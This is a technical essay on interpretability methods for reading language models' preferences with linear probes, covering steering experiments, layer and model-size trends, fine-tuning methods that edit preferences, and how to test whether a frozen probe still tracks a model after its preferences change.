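A probe's weights point in a particular direction in the space of activations, and it would be convenient if that were the only direction carrying information about preferences. Gilg and colleagues tested this by removing it. If ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, they replace each activation x with

x − (ŵ · x) ŵ

which sets the old probe's reading to the same value for every task and leaves everything perpendicular to ŵ alone. With x = (3, 4) and ŵ = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). They then fit a new probe to what is left, remove its direction too, and continue.

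The later probes were almost as accurate as the first on new tasks from familiar topics, but accuracy on topics left out of the fit collapsed once the first direction was removed. Many directions predict utilities on familiar topics, apparently through facts about those topics, but only the first carries over to new ones. Gilg and colleagues therefore claim only to have found a direction that tracks preferences, not the only such direction. The second direction still follows preferences under changed prompts almost as well as the first, so it is more than a topic detector.

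All these checks test whether the probe predicts accurately on ordinary inputs. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, calls this weak decodability. Strong decodability means that the same probe stays accurate, without refitting, when someone changes the inputs that the predicted quantity depends on. Prompts that change a model's preferences can test for this. A third property, steerability, is whether the model uses the signal to make decisions.

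### Does the model use the direction?

A probe can predict accurately using parts of the activations that have little effect on the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) took a probe that detects true statements in Gemma-2-9B and split the model's activations into many small components. Disabling components that mattered to both the probe and the model's answers changed up to 27% of the answers. Disabling an equal number that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and disabling random ones changed 1%. The probe's weights alone did not show which components also mattered to the answers.

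To test whether Gemma uses the preference direction when choosing between two tasks, Gilg and colleagues added the direction to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. The added vector was at most 6% as long as an average activation. Across 150 pairs of tasks, each presented in both orders, the probability of choosing a given task rose from about 0.01 when they steered against it to about 0.99 when they steered towards it. Steering worked even when one task was harmful and the other was not. A random vector of the same length had no effect.

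The effect is very strong, but they chose the 6% limit after looking at the results, and 38 of the 150 pairs contained a task they had already used to choose the layer. The layer also seems to matter. In the earlier write-up, steering with a direction from a later layer moved choices by only about 17 percentage points on pairs where the model had been undecided, although other details of the experiment differed too.

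Steering with the same method barely changed Qwen's choices. Qwen's probe was more accurate than Gemma's at the layers compared (r = 0.946 against 0.874), but the largest swing in choice probability was 0.06, against 0.94 on Gemma. Steering up to forty times harder raised the swing to 0.17 at most. This was a pilot with ten pairs. Qwen also sends each token through only some of its components, and simple steering is known to be weaker on models with this design, so a different method might succeed. There is good evidence that Qwen's activations contain information about its preferences, but steering has so far given no evidence that the probe's direction affects its choices.

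Other work has found the same gap. In a medical setting, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no relation between how confident a probe was about a case and how much steering changed the answer. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) suggests one reason. When its probes could use only directions with a large effect on later computation, steering improved substantially, while median accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes evidently put weight on directions that help prediction but have little effect on later computation.

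Finally, Gilg and colleagues tested whether Gemma depended on the direction by deleting it from every token while the model was choosing. Gemma's choices stayed the same on 98% to 99% of pairs, even when the deletion was at the layer where steering worked best. Deleting a random direction changed more choices, leaving between 75% and 96% the same.

Gilg and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that Gemma's choices depend on many directions, so the model can make them without this one. They also say that removing any one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter. That seems to me to conflict with the random deletions, which also removed one direction but did change choices. Either way, the direction is enough to move Gemma's choices but isn't necessary for them.

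A utility probe is therefore evidence that a model's activations contain information about its choices. On Gemma, adding the probe's direction to the activations also changes those choices. Neither finding guarantees that the probe will still predict the model's choices after an edit. A probe that only detects topics can be as accurate on familiar tasks as one that relies on something closer to valuation. Testing on held-out topics before the edit would expose many topic detectors, and it requires no new forced choices.

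## How well utilities can be decoded in larger models and deeper layers

Probes predict utilities better in larger models. Within a model, they do better from the middle layers onward than in the early layers. The depth trend mainly matters for choosing which layer to probe. The size trend is harder to interpret because large models differ from small ones in several ways, each of which could make a probe more accurate.

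### Larger models

Mazeika and colleagues experimented on open-weight chat models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. For each model they probed, they fitted probes to the 500 outcomes at different layers and kept the layer with the highest test accuracy. The rise described earlier, from near chance to almost the accuracy of utilities fitted directly to the choices, was measured at each model's best layer.

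Taking each model's accuracy from its best layer slightly favors larger models, because they have more layers and so more chances to score high by luck. The smallest Qwen2.5 model has 24 layers and the largest has 80. With 1,000 held-out pairs, chance can shift an accuracy by a point or two, which is too little to explain most of a rise that starts near 50%.

In most of their plots, "scale" means a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects. The score usually goes up with the number of parameters, but a recent model with 7 billion parameters can score higher than one from 2023 with 70 billion. So the plots show trends with capability at least as much as with size.

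Probes for tasks show the same pattern, but the evidence is much weaker. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* (Gilg et al.) reports a higher correlation for Qwen, which has 122 billion parameters, than for Gemma, which has 27 billion, on topics included in the fit. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, falls between them at 0.915. But the three models come from different developers, and the two larger ones use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Qwen uses about 10 billion, so by that count it is smaller than Gemma. Qwen's lead over Gemma is also half as large on topics left out of the fit.

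### Deeper layers

Mazeika and colleagues found that the probe's test error falls with depth. Gilg and colleagues give a more detailed picture for Gemma, where they fitted probes at 20 of the 62 layers. At layer 2 the correlation is already about 0.6. It climbs smoothly to a plateau between layers 26 and 35, then declines slowly up to layer 59, the last one they tested. On the end-of-turn token the peak is 0.825, at layer 32. On the token that names the assistant as the next speaker it is 0.835, at layer 29. (These values are a little lower than the 0.867 from the main test, so the shape of the curve is more informative than its height.)

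A correlation of 0.6 at layer 2 is surprisingly high. The end-of-turn token has no content of its own, and by layer 2 only two or three steps of processing could have brought it information from the words of the task, which leaves little computation for evaluating the task. Based on the squared correlations, the probe at layer 2 accounts for about 36% of the variation in utilities and the best probe for about 70%. About half of what the best probe can predict is therefore already predictable at layer 2, probably from words that indicate the topic. Running the held-out-topic test at every layer would show how much of the improvement in later layers goes beyond topic recognition.

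Other properties follow a similar curve across layers, including some unrelated to values. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) studies word pairs with a customary order, such as "salt and pepper". In a small Qwen model, probes for the strength of that ordering preference performed poorly in the early layers, best across a broad middle-to-late region, and worse near the end. A rise followed by a plateau is therefore not evidence that a probe has found a valuation. The best layer also varied with the activations used. With the same fitting settings, it was layer 14 for the last token and layer 23 for an average over tokens.

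The best depth for a utility probe also varies between models. It is about halfway through Gemma and GPT-OSS-120B but 79% of the way through Qwen, so a layer that worked well in one model is only a rough guide to where to probe in another.

### Accuracy and direction

Probes at two layers can be equally accurate even if the layers encode utilities along different directions. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream's coordinates line up from layer to layer and researchers can compare the weights of probes fitted at different depths. Gilg and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the weights of every pair of probes.

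The early probes, from layers 2 to 17, point in directions almost perpendicular to those of the late probes, from layers 29 to 59. Within the late group, every pair has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and neighbouring layers reach at least 0.8. The directions stabilise from about layer 26. Gilg and colleagues describe a single axis that stays stable across most of the network. That seems generous for the more distant pairs, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, though this is still far more agreement than chance would produce.

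Cosines can also mislead. Suppose two coordinates of the activation always have the same value. A probe with weights (1, 0) and a probe with weights (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet they give every item the same score. In general, if two probes read the same activations, their scores correlate at

r = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the two sets of weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each pair of coordinates varies together. The cosine leaves Σ out.

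A better check is to apply a probe from one layer to the activations of another. Gilg and colleagues did this for every pair of layers. From layer 26 onward, a probe from any layer predicts utilities well at any other, but predictions get much worse when a probe is moved between the early and late halves of the network. This agrees with the cosines, so the change of direction on Gemma is real. For example, a probe from layer 5 works at that layer but would be close to useless at layer 40, even though layer 40 contains more information about the utilities.

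Some of the late agreement comes from the network's architecture. Whatever one layer writes into the residual stream stays there until a later layer overwrites it, so a late probe may be reading something the model computed once, around layer 26.

### Where the probe reads best and where interventions work

Steering Gemma's choices works best at earlier layers than probing does. Gilg and colleagues found that the steering effect rises sharply from layer 17, peaks at layer 23 and collapses above layer 35, with most of it between layers 17 and 26. Probe accuracy reaches its plateau at layer 26.

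The two experiments involve different tokens, which may explain much of the difference. Steering changes the tokens of the tasks, while the probe reads the end-of-turn token that follows them. When Gilg and colleagues repeated their swap of end-of-turn activations one layer at a time, it worked at later layers than steering did. The swap had almost no effect up to layer 24, reversed more than half of the choices between layers 28 and 34, and again had almost no effect at layer 35. Layers 28 to 34 almost exactly match the probe's plateau. They tentatively suggest that the model evaluates the tasks at the task tokens, gathers the result at the end-of-turn token, and has finished reading it by about layer 35.

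At layer 50, a probe still predicts utilities well, but changing the end-of-turn activation there no longer changes the choice. Any layer on the plateau or somewhat beyond it therefore works for predicting choices, but finding the right layer for an intervention requires a separate search.

### Why larger models are easier to probe

Mazeika and colleagues take the trend with size as evidence that larger models have clearer internal rankings, which they call "utility representations". The trend could instead arise because larger models choose more consistently, which would give the probe a less noisy target. Larger models may also represent text better, which would make almost any property of an outcome easier to decode.

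Larger models choose more consistently. Mazeika and colleagues report a correlation of −0.77 between a model's MMLU score and the error of utilities fitted directly to its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes show circular preferences, compared with the 25% expected if a model settled every pair by a coin toss. Larger models are also less likely to choose an option because of its position.

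To find out how much this matters, researchers can measure the utilities twice and calculate a noise ceiling. Suppose each measured utility is a stable value plus random error. If two independent measurements correlate at ρ, even a probe that read the stable values perfectly would correlate with one measurement at only

r_max = √ρ

In the earlier write-up, Gemma's repeat measurements correlate at 0.94, which puts the ceiling on a probe's correlation at about 0.97. The probe's 0.86 is 89% of that. If a small model's repeat measurements correlated at only 0.5, its ceiling would be 0.71, and a probe with r = 0.63 would be doing just as well as Gemma's. Without repeat measurements, the small model's probe would look much worse.

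Comparing probes across model sizes would require an accuracy ceiling for each model. The results of Mazeika and colleagues include a rough substitute, the accuracy of the directly fitted utilities, which noisy choices also reduce. The gap between the probe and the direct fit narrows as models grow, whereas noise alone should leave a similar gap at every size. This suggests that noise is not the only cause, but the evidence is not decisive, because noisy choices may harm a probe with thousands of weights more than a fit with two numbers per outcome.

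Better representation of text is harder to rule out as an explanation. One check is to fit the same text encoder to each model's utilities. Because the encoder is fixed, its predictions can improve only if the utilities become less noisy or easier to guess from the wording. The second is plausible because Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of different models grow more alike with scale. If large models converge on a conventional ranking, in which curing a disease ranks above receiving a mug, a good representation of the text may be enough to predict it.

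A reader of the earlier write-up proposed a test that swaps activations between two models, and the same test can be applied to model size. Researchers would use a large model's activations to predict a small model's choices. If those activations predicted the choices better than the small model's own, the quality of the text representation would explain at least part of why utilities are easier to decode in larger models. Similar preferences should be less of a problem than in the original test, because small and large models resemble each other less.

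Probes for some properties don't improve with model size. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) fitted probes to tell which of five personality traits a questionnaire item was about. At every depth, the probes were nearly as accurate in smaller models as in larger ones from the same family, across sizes between 2 and 8 billion parameters. The paper contrasts this with earlier work in which probes for geographic location improved with size. Small models can probably already recognise a trait from a questionnaire item well, which leaves little room for improvement. So if a utility probe improves with size, the reason can't just be that every property becomes easier to decode, but it might be that utilities are among the harder properties to read from text.

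The cleanest design would compare models of different sizes within one family, where training data and methods are roughly the same. Mazeika and colleagues' list of models includes seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. With two rounds of forced choices at each size and one encoder fitted to all the utilities, researchers could correct for noise and test whether the model's own activations predict utilities better, relative to the encoder, as the model grows. Such a result would greatly strengthen the case that larger models have a clearer internal ranking, although their better grasp of the text could still contribute to the improvement. The published evidence covers parts of this design on different models, with repeat measurements for Gemma and encoder comparisons for Gemma and the larger Qwen-3.5.

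Newer data on consistency come from the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Ren, Li and colleagues. They measured how far models behave as though some experiences are good for them and others bad, using several methods, including forced choices and the models' own reports. The measures agree more closely in larger models. The study covered 56 models, according to Fortune (2026). *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of this kind of evidence, describes the study's central method as building on that of Mazeika and colleagues.

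The stronger correlation could reflect a clearer internal ranking, since the measures aren't just repeats of one questionnaire, but it could also reflect less noise. If two measures would correlate at 0.8 without error, and repeat measurements of each correlate at 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.4. If the repeat correlations rise to 0.9, the observed correlation rises to 0.72, although the underlying relation hasn't changed. The finding is also about behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the internal signal becomes easier for a linear probe to read.

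### Models without chat training

Mazeika and colleagues used chat models, so their trend doesn't show whether the utility information appears during pre-training, when a model only learns to predict text, or during the chat training that follows.

The earlier write-up compares the pre-trained and chat-trained versions of Gemma. Probes worked best at layer 31 in both. On topics left out of the fit, they did worse in the pre-trained version (0.63 against 0.82), and their accuracy also dropped more from familiar topics to these. The gap between versions was widest on harmful requests, security and legal questions, sensitive creative writing, mathematics and coding. Developers concentrate on several of these areas in chat training.

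The probe on the pre-trained model was predicting the chat model's utilities, not the pre-trained model's own. The correlation of 0.63 therefore shows that pre-training produces information from which a probe can partly reconstruct the chat model's ranking, but not that the pre-trained model had that ranking. One proposed explanation is that pre-training may teach a model to represent what its current character values, and that chat training then uses the same mechanism for the assistant. Another is that the pre-trained model represents only the task itself, using features that happen to correlate with the chat model's choices. The second explanation has better support so far, because a strong text encoder came close to the same correlation, with a similar pattern across topics.

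The comparison isn't quite even either, because the probe read the last token of the prompt in the pre-trained model but a token marking the assistant's turn in the chat model. A fairer test would also collect choices from the pre-trained model, perhaps by presenting them as text to complete. Each model had its own probe. Applying the pre-trained model's probe unchanged to the chat model would have been an interesting test of a frozen probe, since chat training changes the weights a great deal.

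Some evidence points to other value-like signals before chat training. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites work by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, who found a "pain direction" in 25 models, some only pre-trained and some trained to follow instructions. This direction responds to harm aimed at the model, including repeated rejection of its work. This is only indirect evidence about utilities, because a direction that responds to mistreatment may not encode preferences between options such as a kayak and a horse.

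### Choosing a layer before an edit

Researchers usually either pick a layer by rule of thumb or fit a probe at every layer and keep the best one, as *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes. For an unedited model, trying every layer is harmless as long as the final test uses items that weren't used to choose the layer.

Choosing the best layer after an edit can make a frozen probe look better than it is. Suppose researchers test frozen probes from five layers and report the one that best predicts the edited model's utilities. If the predictions were unrelated to those utilities, the best of five independent correlations would average about 0.16 with 50 test items and less than 0.04 with 1,000. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the effect of luck would be smaller still. The more serious problem is that choosing the layer this way requires the edited model's utilities, which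 someone using a frozen probe to avoid asking thousands of new questions wouldn't have.

Researchers should therefore fix the layer before the edit, using only the original model. If they also want to know whether the information has moved to another depth, they can report results for each model's best layer as well as the fixed layer. Gilg and colleagues did something similar with retrained Llama models, reporting results for layer 16 throughout and for the best of five layers for each retrained model. The same applies to refit probes, because if the frozen probe stays at layer 32 while the refit probe moves to a better layer, some of the difference between their scores may be due to the layer and not to the edit.

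## How a model's preferences are edited

Some edits change the activations that a utility probe reads, while others may change little except the model's answers to forced-choice questions. The effect depends largely on the training objective. In the best-documented edit, Mazeika and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model from Meta, to choose between outcomes as a simulated citizens' assembly would.

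### The simulated assembly

A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected group of people who discuss a contested question and try to agree on an answer. Mazeika and colleagues simulated one because they wanted a target with less political bias than the model's own preferences. The members were played by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family. For each question, they drew six profiles from 2023 US census data, covering age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status and state. They made each citizen a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability, and had the larger model answer as that person.

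Each of the six citizens votes for one of two outcomes without talking to the others, and the share of votes becomes the training target. If five of the six prefer a national carbon tax to a government shutdown, the target for the carbon tax is 5/6.

Six votes give only a rough estimate of opinion. If the simulated population favours an outcome by 60% to 40%, six random voters will back it 54% of the time, tie 28% of the time, and back the other outcome 18% of the time. The instructions also bias the vote, because they tell Democrats not to assume far-left views and Republicans not to assume moderate ones. In the conference version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues call the edit a proof of concept and list using models in place of people as a limitation.

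The dataset has 12,746 questions, each comparing two of 373 outcomes, and covers about 18% of the possible pairs. Of these questions, 10,196 were used for training and 2,550 were kept for testing.

### The training objective

The objective has two parts. The first concerns the model's choices. For a question q in which a share p of the citizens voted for option A, the loss is

−p log P(A | q) − (1 − p) log P(B | q)

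where P(A | q) is the probability that the model answers with the token "A". This quantity, called cross-entropy, is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the vote shares. With a vote share of 5/6, the loss is 0.69 if the model gives each option 50%, 0.45 if it gives A a probability of 5/6, and 0.78 if it gives A 99%. The model therefore learns how divided the assembly was as well as which option won.

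The second part is meant to keep the rest of the model's behaviour intact. Mazeika and colleagues run the model on ordinary text, taken from a large set of instructions and replies, and penalise any difference between its activations and those of the original model:

Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − hₗ⁰(x)‖²

Here hₗ(x) is the activation after layer l for a text x, and hₗ⁰(x) is the same activation in the original model. The penalty covers every layer, and training minimises the sum of the two parts.

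They also froze the output layer, which converts the model's final activation into a score for every possible next token. If the final activations on ordinary text stay the same, the frozen layer will produce the same predictions, so the model should write much as it did before. The model's answer to a forced-choice question can change only if the final activation changes.

### What the edit achieved

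On the test questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The starting figure is high because the model already shared many of the assembly's preferences.

These two percentages also limit how many choices the edit can have reversed. Agreement rose by 17.4 points, so at least 17.4% of the choices changed. At most 36.2% changed, which would require the original model to have agreed with the assembly on all of the 9.4% of questions where the edited model disagreed. The edited model therefore kept between 64% and 83% of its old choices, and a probe that perfectly reproduced the old choices would get the same share of the new ones right.

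Mazeika and colleagues split the data by question and don't mention holding out any outcomes in either version of the paper. Each outcome appears in about 55 training questions on average, so the 90.6% does not show what the model would do with an outcome it had never trained on. Their test of the outcome probe has the same weakness.

The paper nevertheless says that the edit generalises to new scenarios. Its evidence is a plot of utilities for 150 US policy proposals, on which the edited model appears less politically biased. Neither version of the paper states whether any of those policies were among the 373 outcomes. The same 70-billion-parameter model that simulated the citizens also simulated the politicians on the plot, so the plot is weak evidence about real political opinion.

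The edit carried over less clearly to open-ended questions. The model named its highest-utility option in 36.6% of open answers before training and 30.0% afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues describe this as mostly preserved, but the rate fell by nearly a fifth, which could mean that some open answers still followed the old preferences.

### What the objective means for a probe

Mazeika and colleagues fitted probes to Llama-3.1-8B and elicited new utilities after the edit, but neither the original February 2025 version of their paper nor the NeurIPS version later that year reports a probe on the edited model. The edit's training objective gives some reason to expect that a probe fitted before the edit, if left unchanged, would still predict the old preferences, though this is an inference from the method.

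The first part of the objective acts on the answer to a question about two outcomes. The probe reads an activation from a prompt containing only one, as does the task probe of Gilg and colleagues. Suppose the model gives each outcome o an internal value v(o) and chooses A when v(A) − v(B) is positive. Training could change v itself. It could also leave v alone and add a correction when the model compares the outcomes, so that the choice depends on

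v(A) − v(B) + c · (f(A) − f(B))

where f(o) is some feature of the outcome, such as whether it is a left-wing policy, and c is the size of the correction. Both changes could produce the same choices, but a probe that reads v from a single outcome would detect only the first.

The model can process the same outcome differently depending on the text before it. In a forced choice, the instruction to pick between two options comes before the outcomes, so training can change how the model processes "You receive a kayak" after that instruction without changing how it processes the sentence alone.

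The penalty on activations makes such a narrow change more likely, because it discourages movement everywhere except on forced-choice questions. As written, it is also strong. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers in each activation. If every number moved by 0.01, one activation per layer would add about 13 to the loss, compared with 0.69 for answering a question at random. (If the code averages the differences instead of summing them, the penalty is much weaker.)

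There are reasons to doubt this prediction. The penalty applies to instructions and replies, so it constrains the activations for a lone outcome description only indirectly. The internal value of an outcome may also be the easiest thing for training to change, since one change to v("You receive a kayak") would correct the answers to dozens of training questions. The open-ended results don't show whether the prediction is right, because the old and new preferences overlap so much that answers based entirely on the old ones would often still name the option ranked highest by the new ones.

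If the edit made the narrow change, the probe would still accurately measure a representation that no longer determines the model's choices. Someone who used the probe to check the edit would wrongly conclude that the edit had failed.

### Prompts and adapters

A prompt edits a model's preferences only while it is present, but it can reorder them drastically. Mazeika and colleagues simulated politicians by starting each forced choice with a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden." The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump. Because the prompt comes before the outcome, it can also affect the activations that a probe reads, if researchers include the prompt when they record them.

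Many researchers retrain models with low-rank adapters. They leave a weight matrix W fixed and add the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. An adapter limits how the weights can change, but researchers can combine it with any training objective.

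The effect of a preference edit can depend heavily on the training objective. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six preference-training methods to three small models, all through rank-16 adapters. Some methods made preferred and rejected answers easier for a linear probe to separate, while others made them harder. ORPO also badly damaged a Llama model, cutting its average score on a general chat benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12. If a probe stopped working on that model, the cause might have little to do with preferences.

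### How lasting an edit is

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how easily later training can overturn preferences that earlier training instilled. They took survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, and made eleven mixtures of answers, ranging from all-Republican to all-Democratic. They then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each mixture with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Among the trained copies' answers that matched either party's, the Democratic share ranged from 0% to 99% across the copies. They then trained every copy again on each of the eleven mixtures, using several methods.

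A second round of supervised fine-tuning largely erased the effect of the first. Copies of the model ended up evenly balanced when between 40% and 60% of the new training answers were Democratic, regardless of their starting preference.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, preserved much more of the starting preference. In this method, each training example contains a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, and the loss is

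−log σ( β [ log (P(y⁺) / P₀(y⁺)) − log (P(y⁻) / P₀(y⁻)) ] )

where P gives the current model's probabilities, P₀ gives those of the model at the start of this stage, σ is the logistic curve, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss rewards the model for favouring the better answer more than it did at the start.

With balanced data, DPO left the copies close to where they began, because its loss depends on the model's starting odds. If a share p of the examples for a question favours answer A over B, the loss is lowest when the model's odds of choosing A are (p / (1 − p))^(1/β) times the starting odds. When the examples split evenly, this factor is 1, so the loss is lowest at the starting odds. Cross-entropy on the same data would pull the probability of choosing A to 50% from any starting point. When five of six examples favour A and β is 0.1, a common setting,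 the factor is 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. DPO on the assembly's votes would therefore push the model towards near-certainty, though training would normally stop well before that. To bring a strongly partisan copy back to balance, Liu and colleagues needed data with a clear majority of opposing answers.

For some starting preferences, reinforcement learning could not restore the model's balance with any mixture of data. Liu and colleagues used a method called GRPO, in which the model produces several answers to a question and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a firmly Republican model gives the Republican answer every time, all its answers receive the same score and it learns nothing from the question, which probably explains the failures. Sequences that used both DPO and GRPO after supervised fine-tuning were the hardest to reverse.

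A model's current answers don't show how durable its preferences are. Liu and colleagues took copies of Llama-3.1-8B that had gone through two stages of training and tried to push each one towards the answers of the political party it didn't favour. The flip rate is the share of answers that matched the model's favoured party but changed to the other party's answer. The average flip rates for models that ended up favouring Democratic answers were as follows.

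| Preference after the first stage | Prompt citing a source for the other answer | Prompt ordering the other answer | Steering activations | Scaling back the last stage's weight changes | Further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Neutral | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Republican | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

The models that began as Republican were the hardest to shift with prompts but the easiest to turn back by changing their weights. The 0.59 figure is partly a result of the design, because scaling back the last stage weakens the training that reversed the preference. Further fine-tuning doesn't have this built-in advantage. After three stages of training, it flipped 83% of answers in the models that began as Republican, compared with 28% in those that were Democratic from the start.

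Traces of an earlier preference can therefore survive in the weights of a model that no longer acts on it, and a frozen probe might detect them. The experiment doesn't show that a probe would, because it used only one model family for this comparison, measured survey answers rather than utilities, and didn't include a utility probe.

### Effects on other preferences

An edit aimed at one preference usually changes others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured this by training separate copies of four models, each towards one value from the document in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. They used DPO for 49 values and supervised fine-tuning for 66. They then tested each copy on scenarios in which two values conflict, and scored the change in its support for every other value. If training on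 one value raised a model's support for another from 0.4 to 0.7, the score was 0.5, because the change closed half of the gap to 1. A fall from 0.4 to 0.2 scored −0.5.

These side effects were hard to predict from the values' names or descriptions. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects, while predictions based on the untrained model's activations reached about 0.45. One such method averages activations over replies that support a value, subtracts the average over replies that oppose it, and compares the resulting directions for different values. Even a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, so researchers who edit one preference need to elicit utilities again for all the items they care about.

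Training can also change preferences unintentionally. Liu, Xu and colleagues had partisan models answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests, including one of school-level mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models shifted towards the partisan models' political preferences, although the training data contained no explicit opinion questions. Training that appears unrelated to preferences could therefore make a utility probe out of date.

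## How to test a probe on a model whose preferences have changed

When an old probe is applied to an edited model, its scores can predict the new utilities fairly well even if the probe misses the edit completely, because many edits, like the assembly training, leave most preferences alone. For example, if the new utilities correlate with the old ones at 0.6, a probe that tracks only the old utilities could also reach a correlation of 0.6 with the new ones.

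### Three correlations

Researchers need two sets of utilities for the same items, u₀ from before the edit and u₁ from after it. They also need each item's activation in the original model, x₀, and in the edited model, x₁, at the same layer and token. If the edit is a prompt, they put the prompt before the item when they record x₁. They then set some items aside and fit two probes to the rest: the frozen probe w₀, which predicts u₀ from x₀, and the refit probe w₁, which predicts u₁ from x₁. On the items they set aside, they calculate three correlations:

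- frozen probe: r(w₀ · x₁, u₁)
- similarity baseline: r(u₀, u₁)
- refit probe: r(w₁ · x₁, u₁)

The similarity baseline is the score that a perfect predictor of the old preferences would get on the new ones. The refit probe is fit to the edited model, and its score is a ceiling on how well a linear probe can do on that model.

An old probe can score higher on the changed model and still fall short of the ceiling, the score of a probe fitted to that model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) applied probes that detect harmful requests to later models built from the same base. Tsatsos measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUC rose from 0.908 on the base model to 0.925 on the chat version, but a probe fitted to the chat version reached 0.948.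 Harmful requests had become easier to detect, and the old probe captured only part of the improvement.

Freezing a probe means freezing any rescaling of the activations along with the weights. Tsatsos subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation before applying the weights, and uses the base model's means and standard deviations for the later models too. Recalculating them on the edited model would partly adapt the probe to the edit.

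The held-out items should also be absent from the data used to make the edit. Otherwise the test can't show whether the probe follows a general change in preferences or only changes to items the model has trained on. Refusals can also leave different items in the two sets, because an edited model may decline questions that the original answered. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compares models' behaviour before and after fine-tuning, recalculated its results using only items scored in both models. The results barely changed, but the check takes little work.

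### An example with four items

Suppose a model likes geometry problems and dislikes sonnets, and an edit reverses both preferences but leaves its preferences for two other tasks unchanged. The last three columns show what a frozen probe might output on the edited model.

| Item | u₀ | u₁ | Probe follows u₁ | Probe still follows u₀ | Probe gives u₁ + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry problem | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
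| Recipe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Spreadsheet | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Sonnet | −2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 5 |
| Correlation with u₁ | −0.6 | 1 | 1 | −0.6 | 1 |

Both sets of utilities average zero, so the similarity baseline is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the two sums of squares:

r(u₀, u₁) = (−4 + 1 + 1 − 4) / √(10 × 10) = −0.6

The frozen probe scores 1 if its direction now encodes the new utilities and −0.6 if that direction still encodes the old ones, even if the new utilities are easy to find elsewhere in the activation. For example, suppose each activation has two coordinates, and before the edit the first is u₀ and the second is zero. The frozen probe then has weights (1, 0). If the edit leaves the first coordinate unchanged and sets the second to u₁, the frozen probe still outputs u₀ and scores −0.6, while a refit probe has weights (0, 1) and scores 1.

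In the last column, the correlation is also 1, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. But every score is now positive, so anyone who treats scores above zero as "the model likes this" would misread the geometry problem and the spreadsheet.

Probes for harmful requests have failed in the same way. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a cut-off at which a probe flagged about 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probe or the cut-off. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC, which measures how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons. A frozen utility probe can therefore rank items correctly and still need a new cut-off.

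### Beating the baseline is not enough

The baseline in the example is −0.6, so a probe that outputs noise will beat it. Scores of (1, −1, −1, 1) have zero correlation with both u₀ and u₁, which is 0.6 above the baseline. An outdated probe also rises further above the baseline as it becomes less accurate at predicting the old preferences. If its scores correlate with u₀ at 0.87 and its errors are unrelated to u₁, its correlation with u₁ will be 0.87 × −0.6, or about −0.52.

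When old and new utilities correlate negatively, random scores would beat the baseline, so the frozen probe must also beat zero. Gilg and colleagues judge their probes by the gap above the baseline. For a cruel character set by a prompt, the baseline was −0.146 and the frozen probe scored 0.243, a gap of 0.389. Random scores would have produced 0.146 of that gap. The remaining 0.243 is far too large to be chance on 1,000 test tasks, where unrelated scores would typically give correlations within about 0.03 of zero.

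A probe can beat a positive baseline even if its scores haven't changed. Suppose the old utilities are the sum of a general liking for clear requests and a taste for mathematics, and the new ones are the same liking plus a taste for poetry. If the three parts are independent and have equal variance, the old and new utilities correlate at 0.5, which is the baseline. A probe that detects only how clear a request is will correlate with the new utilities at 0.71, even though it gives the same scores before and after the edit.

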